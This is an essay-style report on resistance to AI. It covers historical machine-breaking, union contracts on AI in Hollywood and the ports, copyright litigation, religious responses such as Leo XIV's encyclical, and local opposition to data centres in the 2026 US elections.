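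The effect of both kinds of scepticism on support for a ban can be written as a simple inequality. Let $p$ be the probability a voter gives to developers building a superintelligence soon if no law stops them, $h$ the harm she expects from it, and $c$ the cost of a law that would work. The law is worth having if

$$p\,h > c$$

Distrust raises $h$ and disbelief lowers $p$. If she thinks the harm would be a hundred times the burden of the law, she should support it whenever $p$ is above 1 per cent. If she thinks $p$ is zero, no burden is worth accepting. Even a ban on a machine she thinks impossible would impose one, because any workable ban also has to restrict some of the research that leads up to it, and she will see useful products delayed for no reason. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years will say that the law can wait, but if Butler was right about dependence on machines,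 it may be much harder to pass by then.

People who don't believe in superintelligence can still favour other AI regulation if they distrust the companies enough. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and two months later he asked the US Senate for a new agency to oversee AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of superintelligence is largely hype that distracts from the harm AI already does to workers and others. They would make good allies for rules on present products, but not for a ban on superintelligence. Their argument could appeal to many people who distrust AI executives, because someone who expects a company to exaggerate may also see its warnings as advertising.

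## Workers and creative industries: bargaining over automation

Many people tell pollsters that they fear for jobs, but few vote on the issue. Workers whose own trade is under threat have far more at stake, and if they belong to a union, everyone who does the job can strike together. English workers fought particular machines two centuries ago, mostly without unions. Since 2023, American unions have won written limits on AI.

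### The Luddites and the threshing machines

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Few objected to machines themselves. The knitters of Nottinghamshire had worked on knitting frames for generations. They wanted employers to pay the customary rates, hire only people who had served an apprenticeship, and stop using wide frames to make shoddy stockings. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, came closer to demanding a ban. Old laws had restricted the gig mill, one of the machines that threatened the croppers, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809.

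The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. A bill to regulate the knitting trade passed the House of Commons that summer, but the Lords rejected it. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

The machines spread anyway. The historian E. P. Thompson cites figures showing that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. In 1816 Luddites wrecked more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough, and he moved the business to Devon.

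Farm labourers may have done better. Threshing by hand, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines and demanding higher wages, often in letters signed "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest followed across 45 counties.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots, using farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to count the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one. That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, and something else may have caused both machines and riots. The paper therefore used soil as a natural experiment.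 Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay should affect riots only through its effect on machines. Consistent with this, parishes with more clay were no calmer than others before 1830.

Comparing a parish entirely on clay with one that had none, and allowing for differences such as population density, they found 0.218 fewer riots and 0.034 fewer recorded machines. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

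$$\frac{-0.218}{-0.034} \approx 6.4 \text{ riots per machine}$$

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The average parish had only 0.3 riots. Most machines never appeared in an advertisement, so each recorded machine probably represents several real ones. Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. They treat that comparison as only suggestive.

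The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only 19. It is less certain whether the labourers delayed the machines. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, which would make this the most successful machine-breaking of the century. Caprettini and Voth reported in the abstract of their 2017 working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. Their 2020 article does not include this result, so the evidence for a delay is much weaker than the evidence that machines caused the riots. A delay is plausible, since a machine in an unguarded barn was easy to burn and labourers were cheap to hire instead.

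### Hollywood's terms for AI

Modern unions can threaten employers with strikes instead of property damage. Hollywood's writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, ended a 118-day strike the same year. Both settlements included rules on AI, and both unions renegotiated them in 2026. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or appearance, and a synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that does not copy any particular person.

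| Subject | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts | AI cannot count as a writer; studios cannot make writers use it and must disclose AI material they hand over | Unchanged |
| Training AI on scripts | Union reserves the right to object | Studio must give written notice if it licenses scripts for training; union may ask to discuss payment |
| Digital replicas | Performer's consent and pay | More detailed rules on notice and consent |
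| Synthetic performers | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain | Studio must show "significant additional value" |

The writers' clause on credit also protects their income. Writers earn less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script, so without the clause a studio could generate a bad draft with AI and pay a writer the lower rate to "adapt" it.

Writers gained little more on AI in 2026. The union's summary, WGA (2026), says that the new contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps all the protections of 2023. The new clause on training lets the union ask for a discussion, but not refuse a licence or insist on payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary fairly light on AI. The union had limited bargaining power and a more immediate priority, its members' health insurance. Their health fund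 was short of money because the industry had shrunk, and the union won contributions worth at least $321 million.

Actors gained more, partly because an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood had alarmed them in 2025. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a memorandum in which producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds significant value. Producers must show this value by comparing the synthetic performer with both a live union member and a digital replica of one, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, but nobody defined "significant additional value". Union leaders told reporters that the test and an arbitration clause would limit synthetic performers to a few edge cases, according to RedShark News (2026). They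 may be right, but much depends on whether an arbitrator would count saving an actor's fee as added value.

Under a 2025 contract for commercials, a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside a human lead owes one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). This removes much of the saving from replacing an actor. Video game employers must report within 90 days of a game's release which characters used a digital replica and how they calculated the performer's pay (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*).

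None of these contracts binds the companies that build the models. A studio may have to pay for using a synthetic actor, but a developer can keep improving the software that generates one and sell it to advertisers and film-makers who haven't signed such a contract.

### What the dockworkers' contract forbids and allows

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In October 2024 its members closed the container ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days, and went back to work after employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The two sides did not settle their dispute over automation until January 2025. Members approved the contract by nearly 99 per cent that February, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). It lasts until September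 2030.

The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for the employers, forbids fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". It also forbids remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. A clause on paperwork bars employers from using automation, AI or quantum computing to do clerks' work.

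Employers can introduce other technology through a slow process. They must write to the union before buying anything, and local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If the negotiators fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute. After up to 30 more days, an unresolved dispute goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay most machines by about half a year, but it cannot refuse them indefinitely. An employer who breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, and the union may stop work if the employer won't admit the breach.

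The contract explicitly allows remotely operated cranes for stacking containers in the yard. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes such cranes at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where they travel part of the way automatically and one person can operate several by video. Each new crane must have its own operator while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time, which removes much of the labour saving. Existing cranes keep their current staffing.

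The ban on full automation was older than the strike, so the union mainly kept and tightened a rule it already had. FreightWaves reported the same "devoid of human interaction" wording when the union was negotiating its previous contract, which took effect in 2018. The union has also long accepted money in place of a ban. When shipping containers began to replace hand-loading, it won a payment on containerised cargo, which has partly compensated displaced workers since 1960.

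Employers argue that dockworkers lose by resisting new technology. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) cites a terminal that had been limited to 775,000 containers. After it installed modern yard cranes, its volume nearly doubled, and hours worked rose just as fast. But this example covers only a terminal that gained cargo, and some of that cargo may have come from other ports, whose workers would then have lost hours.

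The ILA and the shipping company Maersk disagree about how automation affected jobs on the West Coast, where a different union accepted automated terminals. S&P Global reports that the ILA blamed automation in Los Angeles and Long Beach for the loss of some 600 jobs, and that Maersk responded with figures showing more dockworkers on the payroll there. Maersk's figures count anyone paid for at least one hour, so they could rise even if total hours worked fell.

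Dockworkers have unusual power because ships must unload somewhere and one union covers the whole coast. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also publicly supported their fight against automation, although he has since opposed slowing AI. Most workers have much weaker tools. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *No AI Dockworker toolkit* (2025) advises members to use Dutch law, which entitles a works council to consultation before an employer introduces important new technology. Consultation can reveal the employer's plans and sometimes delays them, but the employer can usually go ahead.

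### Copyright suits and the cost of training

Before developers have a product to sell, they must train their models on enormous quantities of human work, including work controlled by authors, artists and publishers. Many of these rights holders have sued developers. In the United States, the developers' main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copier makes something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

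The first big American rulings mostly favoured chatbot developers. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup decided that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books and scan printed books it had bought, but that it had infringed copyright by downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a library. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown no real harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would often be illegal if authors brought better evidence, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

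Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. The settlement was the largest in American copyright history, but it came to less than an eighth of the $13 billion in new investment that Anthropic had announced earlier that month. Alsup's ruling also left developers the option of buying second-hand books for a few dollars each.

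European courts have disagreed about whether AI models infringe copyright. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that a model which does not store the pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this was unlawful copying. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. If other courts follow Munich, developers may have to pay for licences or filter their training data more carefully, but the London case suggests that some would rather train elsewhere.

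Copyright lawsuits have closed one AI start-up and led two others to agree to change their products. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, which made an AI tool for legal research, in 2020. Ross closed within a year because it could not afford to fight the case, and in 2025 a judge ruled that its copying was not fair use. Late in 2025, the music generator Udio settled with Universal and stopped letting users download their songs. Suno, another music generator, agreed with Warner to replace its models with licensed ones.

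None of these cases is known to have delayed a frontier model. Music companies could insist on terms because three firms own most of the famous recordings and a music generator is of little use unless it is trained on music. A general model learns from millions of sources, so losing any one of them hardly matters. Higher costs may even protect the largest developers from competitors who can't afford to pay $1.5 billion.

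### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Legislatures can give workers without a union some of the same protection. Since 2018, European data law has given people the right not to have decisions with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a loan, made solely by a machine. An EU directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a delivery rider or driver. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy.

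California has moved more hesitantly. A 2024 law there stops health insurers from denying treatment based on an algorithm alone. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on automated management, the "No Robo Bosses Act", partly because he thought its notice requirements were unfocused. The state returned to the subject in 2026 with a narrower limit on using AI alone to fire workers.

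The word "alone" leaves employers a loophole, because a manager who approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon has technically made 200 decisions. The EU's highest court narrowed it in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Even a strict rule of this kind restricts how employers use a system's advice but doesn't stop developers from making the system more capable. It might lead some developers to build software that explains its recommendations, because human reviewers need reasons to check.

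### Mixed evidence on jobs

Resistance from workers should grow if AI destroys many jobs, but economists disagree about whether AI has begun to do so. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. AI may not explain all of the relative decline, because interest rates rose over the same period and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The pattern remained, however, when the researchers allowed for shocks to individual firms.

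Other studies find almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024 and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 per cent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. These findings can be compatible with the first, because a severe loss among young programmers barely changes a national average. Both studies also cover a period before AI agents could do long tasks reliably.

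If the losses do fall mainly on people starting their careers, they may provoke less organised resistance than their size suggests. Someone a company never hired has no union, no workplace to picket and no job from which to strike. The rioters of 1830, by contrast, were neighbours who lost the same winter work at the same time, and most had nowhere else to go.

### Why unions rarely bargain over more capable AI

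Organised workers can shape how employers use AI when they control a bottleneck, such as a port or a film set. They have changed how their own trades use the technology, and made it slower or more expensive to introduce. They seldom bargain over whether anyone should build more capable systems, because an employer can concede only what it controls, and a shipping company does not decide what OpenAI trains next. A union also answers to members who want jobs and pay. A strike over superintelligence would face the collective action problem Olson described, because the strikers would lose wages for a benefit that everyone shared.

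Restrictions on use could still slow research indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for larger training runs, but unions are too small for the effect to be large. About 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belonged to one in 2024. If AI sales were spread across the economy in the same way as jobs, and every union halved what its employers spent on AI, developers would lose about 3 per cent of their revenue from those sales. A broad slowdown in adoption would matter much more, especially if it persuaded investors that the profits would come too late. Union contracts can also increase the incentive to automate. A dockworker at the top of the scale will earn $63 an hour by the end of the current agreement, and a higher wage means an employer would save more by replacing him when the agreement expires.

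AI researchers are the one group of workers who control whether the next system gets built. They are scarce, competitors want to hire them, and a company could not easily train a frontier model without them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let it expire, though other companies took over the work. OpenAI's staff showed more power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board gave way within days. The staff had used their leverage to restore the man who was leading the company towards superintelligence, and many of them also owned shares they were about to sell.

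## Religious responses to artificial minds

Churches, mosques and temples claim to speak for humanity, whereas a union bargains for its own members. Religious institutions also have the staff, money and regular meetings that Olson's 20 million customers lacked. Olson thought large groups lobby best through organisations people joined for some other reason, and congregations are a good example. So far the largest religious bodies have asked for good rules and careful use, and hardly any have asked developers to stop, although Turing expected religion to be among the main opponents of intelligent machines.

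### Leo XIV's encyclical

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching. Its title is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), and its subject is AI. According to the press notice for the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. Mint's *Pope Leo warns Silicon Valley is building new Tower of Babel* (2026) gives its length as 42,300 words.

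Pope Leo argues that technology is never morally neutral, because the people who design, finance and use it have already chosen what it is for. *Leo's First Encyclical*, an article on the Catholic website Where Peter Is, quotes his two images of that choice. In one, the builders of Babel raise a tower to heaven out of pride, and in the other, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their city wall together. Leo worries that AI resembles Babel, since private companies with more resources than many governments now drive its development.

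Leo also argues that human dignity is a gift from God that does not depend on ability, and that people go wrong when they treat themselves as projects to optimise. He therefore rejects any plan to replace or surpass humanity. This argument against superintelligence is weaker than it appears, because if human worth does not depend on ability, a machine that did everything better would not reduce it. The argument gives reason to condemn people who would build such a machine to make humans obsolete, but less reason to object to someone who wants it to cure diseases.

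Leo's best-known demand is that AI be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion or death. He asks for independent checks on AI systems, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and a means of appeal. He also wants work protected, including badly paid data labelling and content moderation. DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV’s defense of humanity* also finds repeated calls for global regulation, though its author has long campaigned for a United Nations agency to regulate AI and was probably looking for such calls.

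In the encyclical, Leo neither endorses nor condemns AI as a whole. He comes closest to a prohibition when he denounces autonomous weapons and writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. His other demands would redirect AI, and a company that met them could still build a superintelligence. In *A.I. and the human person*, the theologian Massaro (2026) calls Leo's judgments "measured", which seems right.

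### The Vatican's earlier note on intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, had already mentioned superintelligence by name. It ranks below an encyclical and deals more with philosophy. The departments argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and includes moral judgement, love and the desire for truth, while the word "intelligence" applied to a machine describes only what the system can do. A footnote adds that even a general AI that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature".

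However, functional intelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A system could outwit a government without loving or understanding anything, and superintelligence is usually defined by ability alone. In a passage about weapons, the Vatican says that existential risk "demands serious attention", but it considers malicious people with AI a more pressing danger. It repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons. It also wants people to use AI only as a tool that complements human intelligence. Taken literally, this would rule out a superintelligence that replaced human judgement, though the Vatican makes no such demand of developers.

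Some Catholics go further. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Other faiths

American evangelicals published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019. More than 70 leaders signed it, and The Baptist Paper describes it as the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. The signatories expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities" but denied that it could ever have the worth of a human being. They also said that Christians need not fear the future because God knows it.

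In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports that the same resolution welcomed "unprecedented opportunities for advancement". Such resolutions are not binding, as a former head of the denomination's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023), but they indicate where its members agree. According to the Baptist Messenger (2026), a 2026 resolution affirmed the importance of in-person church as technology grows. Southern Baptists evidently worry about technology replacing church gatherings as well as people.

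Two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, addressed superintelligence in an open letter to President Trump in May 2025. They supported powerful AI tools for medicine and other practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control.

Orthodox Christians have no pope to settle the matter for all their churches. *For the Life of the World* (2020), a statement on social questions that the Patriarchate of Constantinople approved, treats the desire for scientific knowledge as coming from the same source as faith. Vakhtang Kipshidze, a spokesman for the Russian Orthodox Church, suggested in 2023 that the law should forbid developers from giving AI programs human features such as a voice.

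Jewish law has an old precedent in the golem, an artificial man. The Talmud tells of a rabbi who made one and a colleague who returned it to dust, and around 1700 Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who accepted many uses of autonomous machines but kept moral responsibility with people. In 2023 the rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State forbade their followers to use AI at all. This is one of the few outright religious bans, and it covers a community of some thousands.

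Muslim scholars have mostly ruled on particular uses of AI. Nahdlatul Ulama, an Indonesian organisation with tens of millions of followers, decided in 2023 that Muslims may not rely on AI for religious guidance, because nobody can guarantee that its answers are correct. It did not object to the technology itself.

Hinduism and Buddhism also lack a central authority and a settled view of artificial minds. In 2017, engineers in Pune, India, used a robotic arm to wave a ritual lamp before an image of Ganesh. Two years later, a Zen temple in Kyoto installed Mindar, a robot in the form of the bodhisattva Kannon, to preach sermons. The Dalai Lama once told scientists that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if it became a suitable physical basis for consciousness. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement based in Japan, campaigns against autonomous weapons.

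Leaders from many of these traditions have signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM as its first corporate signatories. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and Buddhist and Hindu representatives in Hiroshima in 2024. Its six principles, which include transparency and reliability, forbid very little and are broad enough for both religious leaders and software companies to accept.

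### Which objections apply to superintelligence

The charge of idolatry applies to any AI that people treat as a higher being. The Vatican thinks AI could be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. A superintelligence would make the temptation much stronger, since its advice would usually be better than a priest's or a minister's. But idolatry is a fault in the worshipper, so a church would normally respond by teaching people not to worship the machine.

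Another objection is that makers of artificial minds usurp God's role as creator. The Southern Baptists declared in 2023 that "God alone has the power to create life", and a well-known Islamic tradition warns that God will challenge the makers of images to bring them to life. This objection applies to anyone who claims to have made a living being or a person, but a superintelligence may be neither. The evangelicals of 2019 raised a more relevant objection when they held that God gave humans authority over the rest of creation, so no technology should take it from them. This hardly applies to a translation program, but it is a serious objection to a superintelligence that escapes human control.

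Arguments about the soul apply equally to every machine and give little reason not to build one. They can even reduce support for a ban, because some believers will conclude that nothing without a soul could outdo a human being.

The strongest objection to superintelligence in particular may be that it threatens the dignity of work. John Paul II taught in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that people develop as human beings through work, as well as earning a living from it. Ordinary AI threatens this for some trades, while a superintelligence could do nearly every job. A guaranteed income would not answer the objection, because it replaces only the wage. Many people without religious beliefs seem to feel something similar, since most respondents in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world without work.

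### Laws that deny AI personhood

A few American states have written a similar distinction between people and machines into law. Idaho declared in 2022 that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" would not have personhood. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

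These laws fit the religious view of human uniqueness, but religion isn't their only source. The Idaho and Utah laws also cover nature and animals, and seem to be aimed at least as much at campaigners who want legal rights for rivers as at AI. Corporations are also legal persons, so legal personhood has never required a soul.

None of the laws limits what developers may build. They could still be useful, since a company can't escape a lawsuit by arguing that its AI was responsible, and the Ohio bill would make this explicit. But a superintelligence would not need legal rights to gain power, because it could act through a company whose human directors followed its advice.

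### Believers who want to build it

Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, gives the best-known religious argument against restraining AI. In four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he discussed the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. Thiel thinks such a ruler would now come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising to prevent it. People frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government, which would then halt science. He cites St Paul's warning that sudden destruction comes when people say "peace and safety".

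People who don't believe in the Antichrist can share part of this worry, because a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with access to every large data centre, and a government could abuse that access. But Thiel's argument makes every warning look like a step towards tyranny, so it gives no way to tell a true warning from a false one. His fear of concentrated power applies equally to a company that owned a superintelligence. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, Ross Douthat asked him whether the Antichrist might make good use of the military and surveillance technology that Thiel finances. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that.

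Some gentler religious arguments for building AI are older. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than having children does, since in both cases people only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates". The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, sees technology as one of the ways God raises humans to a higher state. Leo himself wrote in November 2025 that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in divine creation.

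Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Most are not religious, but critics say they have invented a rival faith. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and live indefinitely. *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, compares such hopes with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church devoted to a future AI god. The Vatican objects that transhumanists treat the body as an obstacle when it is part of who a person is. The comparison with religion helps explain why some developers accept enormous risks, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong.

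### Did clerics keep out the printing press?

The Ottoman Empire is the standard example of religion blocking a technology. In the familiar story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, his successor renewed the ban in 1515, and clerics and scribes then kept Muslims from printing until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened a press in Istanbul in the 1720s. Acemoglu and Robinson repeat the story of the bans in *Why Nations Fail* (2012).

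The historian Kathryn Schwartz examined the evidence for the two decrees said to have banned printing in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) and found that nobody has produced the text of either. The story goes back to European writers, including the French traveller André Thevet, who wrote in 1584, about a century after the supposed ban. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and in 1588 Sultan Murad III protected merchants who imported printed Arabic books.

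When Müteferrika asked for permission to print, the empire's chief religious authority ruled in his favour, and clerics checked his proofs. His licence excluded religious works, so the court was probably wary of offending somebody. But he also had trouble finding customers. The historian Orlin Sabev found from estate records that many copies were still unsold when Müteferrika died. Readers were used to manuscripts, and Arabic script needs far more pieces of type than the Latin alphabet.

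Some economists still think that politics delayed printing in the Ottoman Empire. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argued in 2012 that sultans feared the press would weaken the clerics whose approval made their rule legitimate. That may explain part of the delay. But no decree or recorded refusal shows that clerics stopped the press, and weak demand could account for much of the rest. The case is therefore poor evidence that religious leaders can keep out a machine that people are eager to buy.

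### What power religion has over AI

Religious voters could matter most in the United States, where about eight in ten white evangelicals voted for Trump in 2024. His administration opposes a slowdown, and it would find objections from pastors harder to dismiss than those from its usual opponents. Religious groups won funding limits on embryo research partly because they had allies in Congress. They have not yet made superintelligence a comparable test for candidates, and the Southern Baptists' fragmentary agenda suggests they are not close to doing so. Their members might be receptive, since The Baptist Paper cites a poll in which only 28 per cent of Protestant churchgoers said they were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

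Churches also run institutions that buy AI. Catholic hospitals treat about one in seven American hospital patients, and bishops already forbid them to provide sterilisation or abortion. The bishops could also forbid them to let software decide who receives treatment, and Catholic schools could refuse AI tutors. Such rules would affect millions of people, but like union contracts they would govern only how AI is used, and developers would lose little revenue.

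Religious investors can pressure companies directly. In 1971 the Episcopal Church filed a shareholder resolution asking General Motors to leave South Africa because of apartheid. The company sold its business there in 1986, after many other groups had joined the campaign. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders hold a majority of the votes, so a similar resolution could embarrass the company but could not pass without their support.

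Geoffrey Miller's plan to delay AI through moral stigma needs someone to persuade millions of people that the work is wrong. Clergy have long experience of this kind of persuasion, though their followers don't always listen. Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic ban on contraception in 1968, but more than four in five American Catholics now tell pollsters that the Church should allow it. People disregard religious teaching most readily when following it would mean giving up something useful in their daily lives, as chatbots are becoming. Believers would find a ban on superintelligence easier to follow, because they don't already use it.

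### Anthropic at the Vatican

Leo presented his encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on what happens inside AI models. The Catholic website *Where Peter Is* interprets this as a sign that the Church intends to engage directly with the technology. Days earlier, Leo had set up a commission to coordinate the Church's response to AI.

The Church gains expert knowledge from such contacts, and perhaps some influence over the product. Anthropic thanked Bishop Paul Tighe, one of the officials who signed *Antiqua et Nova*, among other outsiders for comments on its January 2026 document on how its Claude models should think and behave. Few critics of AI companies get to comment on a text that developers use in training. It is not public how much Tighe's comments changed the document.

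Appearing beside the Pope makes Anthropic look like a responsible partner, though it doesn't oblige the company to accept independent checks or anything else Leo asks for. The invitation also makes Miller's kind of stigma less likely, because Catholics will find it hard to regard building frontier models as shameful when the Pope has welcomed one of the builders. But Olah's presence gives Catholics a good reason to ask Anthropic which of Leo's demands it accepts, and they could ask its competitors the same question.

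## Local opposition to data centres and the 2026 elections

Unlike churches, county boards can refuse AI companies a building permit. Companies train and run frontier models in data centres, and the largest new centres need huge tracts of land. PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* describes developers going deeper into rural America to find that land. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex on 1,400 acres near the Mexican border.

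A developer usually needs zoning approval from a town or county, a connection from a utility or grid operator, a supply of water, and state permits for construction run-off and for any generators that pollute the air. Being denied any one of these can stop a project at that site. The developer often then moves to the next county, so refusals slow AI only when so many places refuse that the remaining sites are scarce, remote or expensive.

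### How opposition grew

Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, counted at least fourteen states in which towns or counties had paused data centre construction by December 2025. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by June 2025 (WIRED, *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025).

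These totals overstate the losses because they include the full price of delayed projects. In the later period, opponents stopped eight projects and delayed nine. One of the nine was a $17 billion development near Atlanta, which went on hold when its county declared a 180-day moratorium. Construction was also booming, so there were more projects to oppose.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in March 2026, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Gallup had never asked the question before, so its poll can't show a trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 per cent in a survey that ended in March to 61 per cent in June and July, but the share who thought the government had done too little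 to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent.

Gallup and Annenberg polls on local data centres differed by more than 20 points in March, perhaps because Gallup told respondents that the data centre would support AI. Still, few people want one nearby. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, only 14 per cent said they would support a data centre in their community for the AI projects of companies such as Meta and Amazon.

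In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Their article in The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 28 per cent mentioned harm to the environment, often to water supplies, 15 per cent mentioned noise and other damage to their quality of life, and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed a local data centre, though the Republican majority was only 52 per cent.

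Neighbours of a Meta data centre in Newton County, Georgia, blame it for poor water pressure, and Ruddock writes that it reportedly uses about a tenth of the county's daily water supply. Near another Meta site, in Louisiana, car crashes rose by 600 per cent after construction traffic arrived, and a primary school closed its playground as a precaution.

### Forty of 41 ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to the final figures in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add a further review of industrial projects. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an election-night tally of 33, with about a dozen measures still uncounted. Chen's *Election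 results 2026* (2026) gives 46 of 47 for the whole year.

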